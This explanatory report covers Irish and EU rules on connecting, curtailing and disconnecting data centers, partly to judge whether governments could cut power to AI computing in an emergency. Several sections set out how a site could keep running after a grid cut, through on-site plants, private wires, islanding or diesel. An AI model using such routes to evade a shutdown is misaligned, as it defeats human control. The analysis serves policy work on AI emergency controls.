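By 2021 EirGrid had agreed to connect about 1,800 MW of data centers and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. That June, the CRU consulted on three options: keeping the existing process, stopping new connections for several years, or screening applications more strictly. It chose stricter screening but reserved the right to impose a moratorium later, according to The Journal's *Energy regulator decides against moratorium on new data centres connecting to grid*. The enterprise department had told the regulator that a moratorium would be "disproportionate and inequitable".

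The result was a direction of 23 November 2021, known as CRU/21/124, which required EirGrid and ESB Networks to assess each application against several criteria:

- Location: whether the site was in a constrained or an unconstrained part of the grid.
- Generation: whether the applicant could provide a power plant or storage, on site or nearby, at least equal to its demand. The plant had to be dispatchable, meaning that it could run when the grid operator called on it.
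- Flexibility: whether the data center could reduce its consumption at the operator's request, both with and without the help of its own plant.

The direction did not rank these criteria or set a passing score. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The CRU's 3 Criteria for the Connection of Data Centres*, another law firm's briefing, explains that the companies had considerable freedom to decide. If they were not satisfied that a connection would suit the system's needs, they had to stop processing the application. The criteria also applied to projects already in the queue, except those with a fully signed connection agreement.

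An applicant could offer to build a power station and still not know whether it would get a connection, especially in Dublin, where its location counted against it. The law firm Philip Lee found that the grid companies made virtually no new connection offers after November 2021. It calls this a "de facto moratorium", as does William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. Both firms advise businesses that want connections, but environmental campaigners who oppose new data centers also call the period a moratorium.

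Four years of refusing nearly all new connections did not reduce the electricity that data centers used. Their share of Ireland's electricity rose from about 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, and nearly all of that growth must have come from sites that already had contracts. The CRU cites a forecast that existing contracts alone will raise data centers' consumption by more than half, from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, which is an increase in average demand from about 1.1 GW to 1.7 GW.

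### The 2025 decision

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction, for new applications only, with decision CRU/2025236. Its requirements depend on a data center's maximum import capacity, which is the most power its connection agreement lets it draw from the grid. The CRU measures this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data center 1 MVA is roughly 1 MW.

| Maximum import capacity | Power plant | How the plant connects | Renewable electricity |
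| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 MVA | Not required | Not applicable | No minimum |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | Generation covering the full import capacity | Behind the data center's meter | At least 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage covering the full import capacity | Through a separate, separately metered connection | At least 80% of annual demand |

Sites under 1 MVA still have to pass a location check, and developers may not split a large project into small ones to qualify. Data centers in the middle group must become "autoproducers", which generate electricity mainly for their own use. For the largest group, the power plant can be at the same point on the grid as the data center or elsewhere on the same local network, and several data centers can share a plant. Plants in both groups must take part in the wholesale market that the Republic shares with Northern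 Ireland.

A plant has to be larger than the import capacity it covers, because the CRU counts only the part that the grid can rely on after allowing for breakdowns. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) cites the regulator's example of a 30 MVA data center that needs about 34.8 MW of generation, which implies that 86 percent of the plant's capacity counts. The data center can't start up, or increase its demand in stages, until enough of the plant is ready.

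The renewable electricity must come from new projects in the Republic that receive no state subsidies. Owners have six years after the data center connects to reach 80 percent. Because the rule compares annual totals, a data center can run on gas-fired power through a windless night and make up for it with wind power on another day.

An application to connect a data center in a constrained area now fails outright, whereas location used to be one factor among several. According to EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026), an area is constrained if the project would overload any equipment by more than 1 MW, breach the voltage or frequency standards, or push short-circuit currents above their limits. Planned grid improvements count only if EirGrid expects to finish them within three years and sees little risk of delay.

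If the plant performs badly or the renewable share falls short, the grid companies can reduce the data center's import capacity. They can also make the connection non-firm, so its full capacity is no longer guaranteed when the network is under strain. Matheson expects such penalties to be temporary, although the decision doesn't say so. EirGrid's own process also allows it to terminate the connection agreement in serious cases.

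### A 100 MVA application

EirGrid published its process on 20 May 2026, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Data Centre Connection Rules* reports that ESB Networks has published one too. Suppose a developer applies to EirGrid for a 100 MVA AI data center that will draw 100 MW day and night.

The project can't be built in greater Dublin, which EirGrid considers "fully constrained" because the required generator would add to the short-circuit currents. EirGrid thinks Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 MW, so this project might use all the capacity in one of those areas. It is also too big for the 110,000-volt network. EirGrid says it is prudent to assume that the suitable 220,000-volt substations can't take new customers until the mid-2030s, because they have years of other work scheduled.

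The developer then needs a power plant. At the ratio in the regulator's example, 100 MVA requires about 116 MW of generation, before any credit for renewables. Existing plants don't qualify, and neither do plants whose permits limit their running hours. Batteries are allowed, but EirGrid warns that a 100 MW data center with 300 MW of storage could draw 400 MW from the grid while the batteries recharge. In the capacity market, which pays plants for being available, the plant can bid only for one-year contracts, not the ten-year contracts new plants can normally get. The data center's owner would therefore probably have to guarantee much of the plant's income.

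Next comes the renewable electricity. The data center would use

100 MW × 8,760 h = 876 GWh

a year, and 80 percent of that is about 701 GWh. EirGrid calculates that this would take 200 MW of wind farms or 400 MW of solar, and calls the underlying output figures very optimistic. If the grid had to turn away 7 percent of the solar output, the developer would need another 30 MW.

A connection requires at least three linked applications, for the data center, the power plant and the renewable projects. The data center must have a planning application in progress before the developer can hold a mandatory meeting with EirGrid. If the plant and the renewable projects already have their own grid offers, EirGrid expects to make the data center an offer in about seven and a half months. If they are only starting the process, the offer may take up to 18 months. The developer then has two months to accept,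 but cannot do so until the power plant's owner has accepted the plant's offer.

EirGrid first checks the renewable share in the seventh year of operation. If the wind farms produced only 600 GWh that year, they would cover 80 percent of 750 GWh, or an average demand of about 86 MW. Based on the reasoning in its examples, EirGrid could then reduce the site's import capacity from 100 to about 86 MVA.

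Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the 2025 decision effectively ends the moratorium. According to EirGrid's figures, Dublin remains closed to new data center connections, and the three western and southern areas together could take 150 to 300 MW, probably about a decade from now. Developers have expressed interest in a further 6 GW. EirGrid says its estimate could rise if renewable plants connect at the same points as the data centers.

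### The High Court challenge

Three environmental groups want the High Court to overturn the decision. ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) sets out their argument that the rules would lock Ireland into expensive, high-emission gas for years. The broadcaster RTÉ reports that they rely on Ireland's Climate Act and the EU's energy efficiency directive. According to Philip Lee, they also object that 20 percent of demand doesn't have to be met with renewable energy.

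The court allowed the case to proceed on 27 April 2026, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026), and the hearing began in mid-November. The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports that the regulator's lawyers denied any breach of climate law and told the court that the regulator's primary role is to protect security of supply. News outlets do not appear to have reported a judgment by early December.

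A recent Supreme Court ruling in another case may help the groups. TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres, it's about data centres* quotes Fred Logue, a planning and environmental lawyer, who reads the ruling as meaning that anything manifestly inconsistent with Ireland's carbon budgets must be refused. EirGrid may have to rewrite its process if the groups win, and it has warned applicants that they proceed at their own risk. Data centers already running would keep their connections because the case concerns the rules for new ones.

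### Using the connection rules to stop a running site

The 2025 decision does little to help the state stop a data center that is already connected. Existing sites keep their current terms unless they ask for more capacity, in which case the new rules apply only to the increase. Even at a new site, the powers to reduce capacity depend on a real failure by the plant or the renewable projects. EirGrid couldn't honestly use them against a compliant data center because of the model being trained there. A justified reduction might also leave every chip running, because data centers usually draw less than their full capacity.

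Connection control could be more useful if the CRU wrote a right to interrupt AI computing into the standard connection contract, much as Hydro-Québec has done for cryptocurrency mines in its price list. The CRU must approve any change to EirGrid's standard terms. But according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*, it maintains that it can't lawfully impose emissions caps through connection policy, even though Ireland has a law on climate change. Given that view, it would almost certainly want new legislation before adding a condition about dangerous AI.

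The decision also weakens an existing control by exempting compliant data centers from mandatory demand curtailment, the emergency procedure that makes large users take less power from the grid. William Fry notes that these data centers can still be subject to emergency load shedding.

### Whether the required plants could keep a site running

A data center of 10 MVA or more is unlikely to be immune to a grid cut, even if it has a power plant as large as its demand. The plant must have its own bay (the set of switches and breakers that connects it to a substation), and its electricity reaches the data center through the public grid. If EirGrid opened the breakers on the data center's lines, the data center would lose power even if the plant next door were running at full power. A plant elsewhere on the local network would help even less.

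EirGrid also dispatches the plant, so it could tell the operator to shut the plant down. EirGrid's process doesn't require the plant and the data center to be able to run together while disconnected from the grid.

If engineers isolated a whole substation by opening the lines that lead into it, a data center and a power plant attached to the same equipment inside might stay connected to each other. The plant could then keep the data center running, but probably only if somebody had designed the two to run as an island, separate from the grid. EirGrid can avoid the problem by opening the data center's own breakers, usually on two lines.

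An owner could try to run a cable directly from the plant to the data center. The government is preparing legislation on such private wires, which EirGrid did not take into account when it wrote its process. If the law lets a large data center take power directly from its plant, and the owner adds the right controls, cutting grid power might no longer shut the data center down. The legislation could address this by requiring a breaker on the private line that the authorities can open.

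Smaller sites are more likely to keep running if grid power is cut, because a data center of 1 to under 10 MVA has its power plant behind the meter. The plant must cover the site's full import capacity, and its permit can't restrict it to emergencies. With suitable switches and controls, it could power the computers for as long as fuel kept arriving. By the same calculation as for Microsoft's Atlanta site, a 9 MW data center could run the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s, enough to keep a finished model in use.

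Matheson points out that at large data centers, the plant that the new rules require is separate from any backup generation the site may need. A cut at the data center's own breakers would therefore leave a typical large site running on its diesel generators, as it would have without the new rules.

### Gas-only data centers

A data center developer who can't get a grid connection could ask for a gas connection instead and generate all the electricity on site. Irish officials call such data centers "islanded".

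Arthur Cox's *New Connection Policy for Data Centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that the CRU's decision repeats the state's position that islanded sites powered mainly by fossil fuel are not in line with national policy. But the decision does not ban these sites, and it adds no new rules for gas connections. It is unclear whether Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned company that runs the pipelines, could refuse an otherwise valid application on policy grounds alone.

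To stop an islanded data center, the government would have to cut off its gas or order the owner to turn off the engines. The CRU plans to consult on interruptible gas connections, which would let the gas network operator stop supply under agreed conditions. Such a contract could make it faster to cut off the gas if its conditions covered an AI emergency. However, a data center that accepts interruptions has a good reason to store diesel, so it could well keep running after the gas stopped.

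## Ireland: reducing or cutting supply to connected data centers

EirGrid can make operating data centers take less power from the grid. It has a procedure for electricity shortages, which it may never have used, and in June 2026 it sent customers a new one for a different problem. Data centers now make up so much of the island's demand that losing most of them in the same second could cause a blackout, so a government that wanted to cut them all off would have to do it gradually.

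### Mandatory demand curtailment

Mandatory demand curtailment, the procedure for shortages, applies to large customers connected at 110,000 volts or above, including the biggest data centers. In a system emergency, EirGrid can instruct them to cut their demand by up to 75 percent with one hour's notice, according to a 2024 statement in Oireachtas records.

EirGrid can try milder options before ordering mandatory curtailment. When spare supply runs low, it issues a system alert, which prompts the industry to take steps planned in advance. Some large users are also paid through the electricity market to reduce their demand. There were two alerts in the winter of 2023/24, one in November after several power plants broke down during calm weather, and one in January after Storm Isha damaged transmission lines. EirGrid ordered no mandatory curtailment in the year to May 2024, and there seems to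 be no public record of an order in any other year.

The procedure reduces demand on the grid but may not reduce computing. In 2021, Ireland feared blackouts because of calm weather and power plant repairs. Mark Foley, then EirGrid's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that data centers would switch on their generators if EirGrid declared an emergency, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres will use generators in case of winter power emergency*. A 100 MW data center ordered to cut its grid demand by 75 percent could take 25 MW from the grid and generate the other 75 MW itself. If it had enough diesel for 48 hours at full load, it could comply for 64 hours without turning off any chips.

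It is unclear what would happen to a data center that refused to reduce its demand. No public account of the procedure seems to include a fine. But EirGrid has a wider power, called demand control, to reduce customers' demand when the security of the grid requires it. In an emergency, it could presumably open the breakers of a customer that ignored an instruction, cutting off all of its grid power rather than 75 percent.

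The exemption from mandatory curtailment in the 2025 connection decision almost certainly doesn't cover any operating data center yet, because EirGrid published its process for the new connections only in May 2026. The exemption will matter more in the 2030s, when a growing share of the largest sites could be exempt.

An Irish minister doesn't appear to have any power to order a cut for a reason unrelated to the grid. Mandatory curtailment requires a system emergency, and a dangerous AI model would not create one just by running while the grid had plenty of power. EirGrid could act on its own authority if an AI system attacked the grid's control software. Otherwise it would have good legal grounds to refuse a minister's request, and the CRU doesn't answer to the minister. The government would probably need a new law. That could be quick, since the Irish parliament passed a law to liquidate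 a state-owned bank in a single night in February 2013, though the officials drafting it had the advantage of knowing exactly which bank they wanted to close.

### Five sudden losses of demand

Data centers in Ireland already disconnect from the grid in large numbers without being ordered to. The cause is usually a short circuit on the transmission network, which makes the voltage dip over a wide area. Automatic equipment isolates the fault, and the voltage recovers within about 100 milliseconds, according to the CRU. Most customers carry on as before, but in most data centers the dip causes battery systems to take over from the grid, even at sites far from the fault.

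The data centers then return to grid power automatically over about a minute. During that minute, power stations produce electricity that nobody is using. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026) lists five such events. The last column below is an estimate of the total power the data centers were drawing at the time, calculated by dividing each loss by its share of that total.

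| Date | Location of the fault | Demand lost | Share of data center demand | Implied total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 January 2022 | Line in the Limerick area | 74 MW | 16% | 460 MW |
| 13 December 2022 | Line in the Dublin area | 204 MW | 34% | 600 MW |
| 26 January 2025 | Equipment at Poolbeg, Dublin | 321 MW | 44% | 730 MW |
| 8 May 2025 | Line between North Wall and Poolbeg, Dublin | 387 MW | 52% | 740 MW |
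| 6 June 2026 | Equipment at Poolbeg, Dublin | 480 MW | 52% | 920 MW |

The share was the same in the last two events, so the loss grew between them only because data centers were using more power. EirGrid kept the grid stable each time.

All five were single-phase faults, which affect one of the three conductors that carry power on a high-voltage line. A three-phase fault would cause a much larger loss. EirGrid estimates that some credible faults could disconnect 90 percent of data center demand from the grid. This figure comes from computer models of each site's protection equipment, and nothing that severe has happened yet. The models depend on information from the data centers' owners, and in May 2026 EirGrid was still urging the owners to provide accurate models.

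Data center demand averaged about 900 MW in May 2026 and peaked at around 1,000 MW in June. EirGrid judges that the island's power system can survive a sudden loss of up to 900 MW of demand (the load rejection limit), which is about 90% of that peak. Sargent (2026) reports in *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold* that documents released under freedom of information confirm the June peak.

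The five events are also evidence that data centers can stop drawing power from the grid and keep computing. EirGrid says the response keeps services to customers running. The data centers probably lost very little computing when their demand on the grid fell by 480 MW at 5:03 a.m. on 6 June.

### How fast the frequency would rise

The large generators on the grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe. When demand suddenly disappears, steam and gas keep driving the turbines just as hard, so the surplus energy makes the turbines and generators spin faster.

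The energy stored in a spinning machine grows with the square of its speed, so adding 2 percent to the energy raises the speed by only about 1 percent. That is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the first moment after a loss:

rise in frequency (Hz per second) = 50 × lost demand ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Demand is in megawatts and stored energy in megawatt-seconds. EirGrid keeps at least 28,000 MW-seconds on the system. That sounds like a lot, but 1,000 MW of data centers use the same amount in 28 seconds. For a loss at the load rejection limit, the formula gives

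50 × 900 ÷ (2 × 28,000) ≈ 0.80 Hz per second.

The safety standard is 1.0 Hz per second, and EirGrid's analysis tools use 0.9 to leave a margin. The minimum used to be 23,000 MW-seconds, until EirGrid raised it with the help of two large synchronous condensers, heavy machines that spin in step with the grid without generating power. The effect of the change is easy to calculate:

| Sudden loss | With 23,000 MW-seconds | With 28,000 MW-seconds |
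| --- | --- | --- |
| 480 MW, as in June 2026 | 0.52 Hz per second | 0.43 Hz per second |
| 900 MW, the load rejection limit | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 MW, all data centers at the June peak | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 1,800 MW, 90% of contracted demand | 1.96 | 1.61 |

These are worst cases, because the system often has more than the minimum stored energy. The bottom row is still a concern for the next few years, because Irish data centers have contracts for about 2,000 MW. If they used all of it, a severe fault could make the frequency rise at 1.6 times the permitted rate.

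If the frequency changes too quickly, protective equipment may disconnect generators that would otherwise have helped. The island could then go from too much power to too little within seconds. The CRU warns of system-wide outages that EirGrid could not control, which would also affect homes and essential services.

A separate limit applies to how high the grid's frequency can rise. The standard allows up to 51 Hz, and EirGrid's tools use a limit of 50.8 Hz. At 0.80 Hz per second, the frequency would reach 50.8 Hz in one second if nothing responded. More stored energy slows the rise but doesn't stop it. Something has to remove the surplus almost immediately, so EirGrid relies on batteries that start charging and wind farms that reduce their output. As a last defense, an automatic scheme disconnects wind farms.

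EirGrid has simulated what the grid would need to withstand the loss of 2,300 MW, made up of 1,800 MW of data centers and 500 MW of exports to Britain. Keeping the frequency from rising faster than 0.9 Hz per second would require 59,000 to 60,000 MW-seconds of stored energy. The formula, which ignores everything after the first instant, gives a reasonably close figure of about 64,000. Even with that much stored energy, the frequency would go too high. EirGrid would also need batteries able to absorb about another 700 MW, and would still have to disconnect many wind farms.

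### Cutting power in stages

A government could run into these limits if it ordered EirGrid to disconnect every large data center at once. At the June peak, that would remove 1,000 MW of demand. The frequency would initially rise by 0.89 Hz per second, just within the standard, but the lost demand would be 100 MW above the load rejection limit, and the frequency might go too high before the batteries and wind farms could offset the loss.

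Disconnecting the data centers in stages should avoid the problem. EirGrid hasn't published a plan for this, so the following is an inference from the formula and past events. If the control room disconnected the sites in three groups of about 333 MW, ten minutes apart, each step would make the frequency rise at about 0.3 Hz per second. Each group would be roughly the size of the loss in January 2025, which the grid survived without any warning. Between steps, EirGrid would tell power stations and wind farms to produce less.

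A more cautious schedule of ten 100 MW steps, five minutes apart, would take 45 minutes. EirGrid might prefer it on a summer night, when island-wide demand can fall to about 3,100 MW and the data centers account for nearly a third of it. EirGrid could also stop exports to Britain beforehand, so that an interconnector fault during the operation didn't add to the loss of demand.

Disconnecting a single data center would require less care than disconnecting many at once. Cutting off a 100 MW site would initially raise the grid's frequency by less than 0.1 Hz per second. Opening its breakers would not cause a voltage dip like the one a short circuit causes, so other data centers would probably stay connected. Ireland probably has few large AI sites, and EirGrid could disconnect them within minutes if it knew which they were.

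Mandatory demand curtailment would also stay within the limit. If every data center cut its demand by 75 percent in the same second, total demand would fall by 750 MW at the June peak, and in practice the reductions would be spread over the one-hour notice period. Making a cut in stages therefore adds less than an hour, while the generators at an ordinary data center can run for one to three days.

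EirGrid would have to be just as careful when it restored power, because the grid's frequency would drop if 1,000 MW of demand came back at once. EirGrid is already considering whether data centers should coordinate with the control room before returning to the grid after a fault, since a quick return could cause further problems if wind farms had disconnected in the meantime.

### The June 2026 curtailment procedure

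EirGrid at first managed the risk mainly by placing limits on the rest of the system. It limits exports on the three interconnectors to Britain, since a fault on one of them could cut off its exports and also cause data centers to stop drawing grid power. If a fault cut off 500 MW of exports, the grid could safely lose only 400 MW of data center demand at the same time. EirGrid also keeps batteries no more than 85 percent full and restricts how fast they charge, so they have room to absorb a surplus. It has postponed a trial that would have let wind, solar and imports supply more of the island's power at any one time.

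These measures raise electricity bills and waste some renewable power, and they can't keep up with the growth of data centers indefinitely. In April 2026, EirGrid's *Grid Code Modification Recommendation Form* stated that demand had not yet reached the level at which the control room would need to manage it in real time, but demand had reached that level by June.

On 30 June 2026, affected customers received a new procedure for curtailing demand, according to Arthur Cox (2026), which expected it to be in use in July. Under the procedure, EirGrid instructs data centers to reduce their demand so that the amount a fault could disconnect stays within 900 MW. For example, if data centers were drawing 1,100 MW and a fault could disconnect 90 percent of that, the possible loss would be 990 MW. EirGrid would need them to cut demand by 100 MW to bring the possible loss down to 900 MW. The notice period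 and the penalty for refusing don't seem to be public, and there are no reports that EirGrid has given such an instruction.

This procedure is closer to what a government would want in an AI emergency than mandatory demand curtailment is. It applies specifically to data centers, and EirGrid can use it when electricity is plentiful. Regular use would give the control room practice in reducing data centers' demand at short notice. But its purpose is to protect the grid, so EirGrid could not use it to stop a particular model when the possible loss was only 600 MW. A data center could also comply by running on diesel, as it could in a shortage.

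### Requiring data centers to ride through faults

EirGrid wants data centers to stop dropping off the grid in the first place. Its solution is a change to the Grid Code, the technical rules for everyone connected to the transmission network. The change, known as MPID345, sets three requirements for existing and future sites on that network:

- They must stay connected during a voltage dip, as long as its depth and duration are within a set profile. This is called fault ride-through.
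- They must stay connected while the frequency changes at up to 1 Hz per second, measured over half a second.
- They must return to at least 90 percent of their earlier demand within half a second of the voltage recovering to 90 percent of normal.

The last requirement makes the biggest difference to the grid, because data centers currently take about a minute to return to grid power. Generators, wind farms and batteries already have to stay connected during faults. EirGrid expected most existing data centers to be unable to comply at first, so it proposed a temporary exemption, or derogation. A data center that joined the group scheme would have 24 months to comply, submit a plan within three months and report progress every three months.

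In return, the data center would accept a usage cap, which EirGrid calls a Demand Utilisation Threshold. The cap limits the monthly average of the demand that can't yet ride through a fault. EirGrid's *Compliance and Derogation Framework Proposal* (2026) bases it on the site's highest monthly average in 2025, plus a margin. Brief peaks can exceed the cap by up to 10 percent.

Suppose a data center has a maximum import capacity of 100 MVA and a cap of 60 MVA. It can average 60 MVA over a month and peak at 66 MVA. If the owner upgrades the equipment behind 30 MVA of that demand so that it rides through faults, that part no longer counts toward the cap. The site can then draw 90 MVA on average. Once the whole site complies, the owner can use the full 100 MVA. A company with several data centers could also share its caps among them.

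The caps would stop a typical data center from using the rest of its contracted power until it had better equipment, but they wouldn't force it to turn off chips it was using in 2025. Irish data centers use only about half of their contracted power, so for the next two years the caps could restrict new computing more than any rule about new connections does.

### Industry's objections

The Electricity Association of Ireland's *Proposed Fault Ride-Through Requirements for LEUs* asked for a delay. The association, which represents electricity companies, questioned whether large customers could meet a standard written for generators, and at what cost. It objected that applying the rule to existing sites would be unusual in the Irish market and could discourage investment. It also complained that EirGrid was rushing the change and had not consulted enough.

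Data center owners raised more practical problems. They would have to order, test and install new equipment at sites that can't easily shut down, with few specialists available to do the work. Some wanted to wait until their current battery systems wore out. Companies that rent out space pointed out that they don't control their tenants' servers. Several owners had used more power in 2024 than in 2025 and thought the caps should reflect that.

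EirGrid conceded some of these points. It doubled the exemption from 12 to 24 months and added the allowance for peaks, but it refused to use the 2024 figures. Owners also complained that they couldn't see the control-room measurements behind their caps. EirGrid then offered to use billing-meter readings, or the higher of the two readings. With the higher reading, peaks could exceed the cap by only 6.5 percent.

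The claim that data centers can't meet the standard now looks weaker. SONI's *SPID 03 2025 Demand Fault Ride Through Proposal* (May 2026) reported that acceptable technical solutions existed and that data centers in the Republic would apply them once the rule was approved. SONI runs the grid in Northern Ireland and wants a similar rule there before the first large data center connects, so its report isn't independent evidence. A solution that works at one site could also take years to install at all of them.

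The regulator's technical adviser, the consultancy TNEI, sided with EirGrid on the main question. It found no workable alternative to ride-through at the data centers themselves and recommended approving the rule urgently, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Seeks Further Representations on Data Centre Fault Ride Through Rules* (2026). But it wanted to give data centers six months, not three, to submit their plans, and it worried that the group scheme's terms might encourage owners to stay out, which would prolong the risk. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through Overview Document* (2026) mentions similar measures in Texas and Finland, and Australia's energy rule-maker published a draft standard in March 2026.

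### The regulator's decision

The CRU approved the rule sometime after its last consultation closed on 29 July 2026. According to Arthur Cox's summary on Mondaq's *Ireland* page for utilities, customers who can't comply must use the exemption process, and the caps effectively limit data centers' maximum import capacity. EirGrid proposed that the rule take effect five weeks after approval. If the CRU kept that timetable and the 24-month exemption, data centers will have until at least September 2028 to comply.

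The decision is a precedent for changing the connection terms of existing sites. Arthur Cox had called it unusual for such a framework to affect customers' rights under their connection agreements. A government could try to use the Grid Code, with the CRU's approval, to create a right to interrupt AI computing at existing sites. It would need a much stronger legal basis than EirGrid had, because EU law requires these rules to be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and EirGrid could show that the whole island was at risk. It would also have to start early. EirGrid held its first industry webinar on the problem in April 2024, more than two years before the CRU approved the rule.

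Arthur Cox also expects the new requirements to make reliable on-site generation more important to data centers, which could make a deliberate cut less effective.

Fault ride-through lets equipment survive a tenth of a second of low voltage, but the equipment still needs a supply afterwards. It therefore doesn't protect a data center from an open breaker, or make it any safer for the grid to cut off all data centers at once. If their demand grows to the 2,000 MW in their contracts, disconnecting them all at once would raise the frequency by about 1.8 Hz per second with today's minimum stored energy. EirGrid would then need to disconnect them in at least three stages to keep each loss of demand below 900 MW.

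## How European Union rules let grid operators disconnect customers

EirGrid's emergency powers come partly from European Union rules. These rules let grid operators disconnect customers, including individual large sites, when the grid is in danger or electricity is running short. No EU institution can disconnect customers itself, so 27 governments and their grid operators would have to cooperate to cut power to AI computing across the Union.

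### Who controls the breakers

Transmission operators and distribution companies can open the breakers on their own networks. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), known as the emergency and restoration code, contains the main rules for doing so in an emergency. The code required every transmission operator to write a system defense plan for stopping a disturbance from becoming a blackout. The operator has to review the plan at least every five years.

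The plan lists the measures the operator will carry out itself and those it assigns to distribution companies and "significant grid users". The code counts sites connected directly to the transmission network as significant grid users, so the category includes many of the largest data centers.

National regulators approve parts of the plan and settle disputes between customers and operators. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, monitors how countries apply the code. ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between national energy regulators, lists the information ENTSO-E must report to it. The code gives neither body the power to order a disconnection. The Commission writes the technical rules but doesn't operate the grid.

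### Automatic disconnection

When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency drops below 50 Hz. If it drops far enough, relays (devices that measure the frequency and trip a breaker) automatically start disconnecting customers. The code sets different levels for each synchronous area, a region whose generators all turn in step. The percentages below are shares of a country's total demand.

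| | Continental Europe | Nordic countries | Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency at which disconnection starts | 49.0 Hz | 48.7 to 48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
| Demand to disconnect at that point | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Frequency of the final mandatory step | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Total demand to disconnect by then | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Largest single step | 10% | 15% | 12% |

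Between the first and last steps, the target rises in a straight line as the frequency falls. At 48.5 Hz in continental Europe, a country should have disconnected

5% + (45% − 5%) × (49.0 − 48.5) ÷ (49.0 − 48.0) = 25%

of its demand, give or take seven percentage points. Operators should avoid adding any deliberate delay, so a customer loses power within a fraction of a second of the frequency crossing the threshold.

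The automatic scheme is the fastest kind of disconnection, but it would be almost useless against AI computing. Its relays respond to frequency, so a minister can't trigger them with an order. To trip them on purpose, someone would have to lower the frequency across an entire synchronous area, and every country in it would then have to drop at least 5 percent of its demand.

The relays are also usually in the wrong place to disconnect a large AI data center. Distribution companies tend to install them on feeders, the lines that carry power from a local substation to a neighborhood or an industrial estate. A 200 MW AI site with its own high-voltage connection isn't on a feeder, so it would probably keep its supply, while a small server room on a feeder would lose power along with the homes and shops around it.

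An operator could install a relay on a large site's own connection. The code uses net demand, meaning consumption minus local generation. On a sunny day, a feeder with many rooftop solar panels may have almost no net demand, so disconnecting it hardly helps the grid. Disconnecting a data center would help more at such times, because it draws a lot of power at all hours. Even with such a relay, the site would lose power only when the whole grid was in serious trouble.

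### Manual disconnection

Control-room staff can also disconnect customers by hand. The code allows this when equipment is overloaded, when voltage is too low, or when extra generation and help from neighbors can't cover a country's power shortage. The transmission operator tells each distribution company only how many megawatts to disconnect, and the company must do so "without undue delay". Whether a particular data center loses power therefore depends on which lines the company has chosen.

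Other articles of the code let a transmission operator act against one large user, and are the closest thing in EU law to a switch for a single data center. If the frequency or the flows on the network go outside their safe limits, the operator can disconnect a significant grid user or set the power level it must keep to. A 100 MW data center told to stay at 20 MW would have to do so until the operator gave a new instruction, though it could presumably generate the other 80 MW itself.

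ENTSO-E's *Data centres and the power system* (2026) counts more than 10,500 data centers in Europe with at least 50 kW of computing equipment, but only 17 with 50 MW or more. Most of the others probably connect to distribution networks, so the transmission operator would have to go through the local distribution company to cut them off.

The code doesn't define "without undue delay" in minutes. An operator with remote control of the breakers on a site's own line could probably disconnect the site within minutes of deciding to, while an instruction that passes through a distribution company would take longer. For some measures in a defense plan, the operator must also coordinate with the affected parties in real time, and a party can refuse an action that would break a technical, legal or safety constraint. The operator must then refer the refusal to an authority or, if there is no time,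 take an equivalent action that affects the refusing party as little as possible. A data center might use this procedure to delay a cut, or to have the operator cut off someone else.

The defense plan must list high-priority users and the special terms under which they can still be disconnected. The transmission operator proposes the list, or the principles for choosing who goes on it, and the regulator has six months to decide. National law can decide this instead. The code doesn't specify which types of customer get priority, so a data center that runs hospital records might be on the list in one country but not in another.

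Disconnecting AI sites in continental Europe would need less care than in Ireland. Operators on the continental grid hold reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3 GW, more than the roughly 2 GW of AI data centers that Europe 2031 expects in all of Europe by the end of 2026. However, a significant share of Europe's AI computing is in the Nordic countries, which have a smaller grid. Grid operators there might have to disconnect the sites in stages.

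### What governments may do in a shortage

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2019), on risk preparedness, covers longer or wider shortages. It applies to an "electricity crisis", which is a present or imminent significant shortage of electricity, or a situation in which supplying customers is impossible. Each country defines a significant shortage in its own plan.

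The plan must explain when operators may disconnect customers manually. It must also say which categories of user national law protects from disconnection, and justify that protection on grounds of public safety and personal security. Each country chooses a ministry or regulator to write the plan and update it every four years. The Commission can recommend changes, but the country can refuse if it explains why.

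In a crisis, the same ministry or regulator consults the transmission operator, declares the crisis and informs the Commission and neighboring countries. It must then follow its plan as far as possible. The regulation classes forced disconnection as a non-market-based measure, meaning one that departs from market rules or commercial agreements to ease an electricity crisis. A government may use such a measure only as a last resort, when market options have run out or are clearly not enough. The measure must be necessary, proportionate, non-discriminatory and temporary, and it may not unduly distort competition.

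Suppose a country expects to be 800 MW short of electricity on a January evening, and factories and data centers have offered to cut their demand by 500 MW for payment. The government would have to accept these offers first. It could then force customers to cut the remaining 300 MW, but it couldn't use the shortage to switch off 2,000 MW of data centers. It would have to be able to justify how it divided the forced cuts among customers, and it would have to reconnect them when the shortage ended.

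A country's measures must also not endanger another member state's electricity supply, and countries with the technical ability to help must offer assistance on terms agreed in advance. The country that receives help pays for the electricity, its transmission and other reasonable costs, which can include compensation that the helping country owes to its own customers. If Belgium disconnected data centers to supply France, and Belgian law entitled their owners to compensation, France would ultimately have to pay for it.

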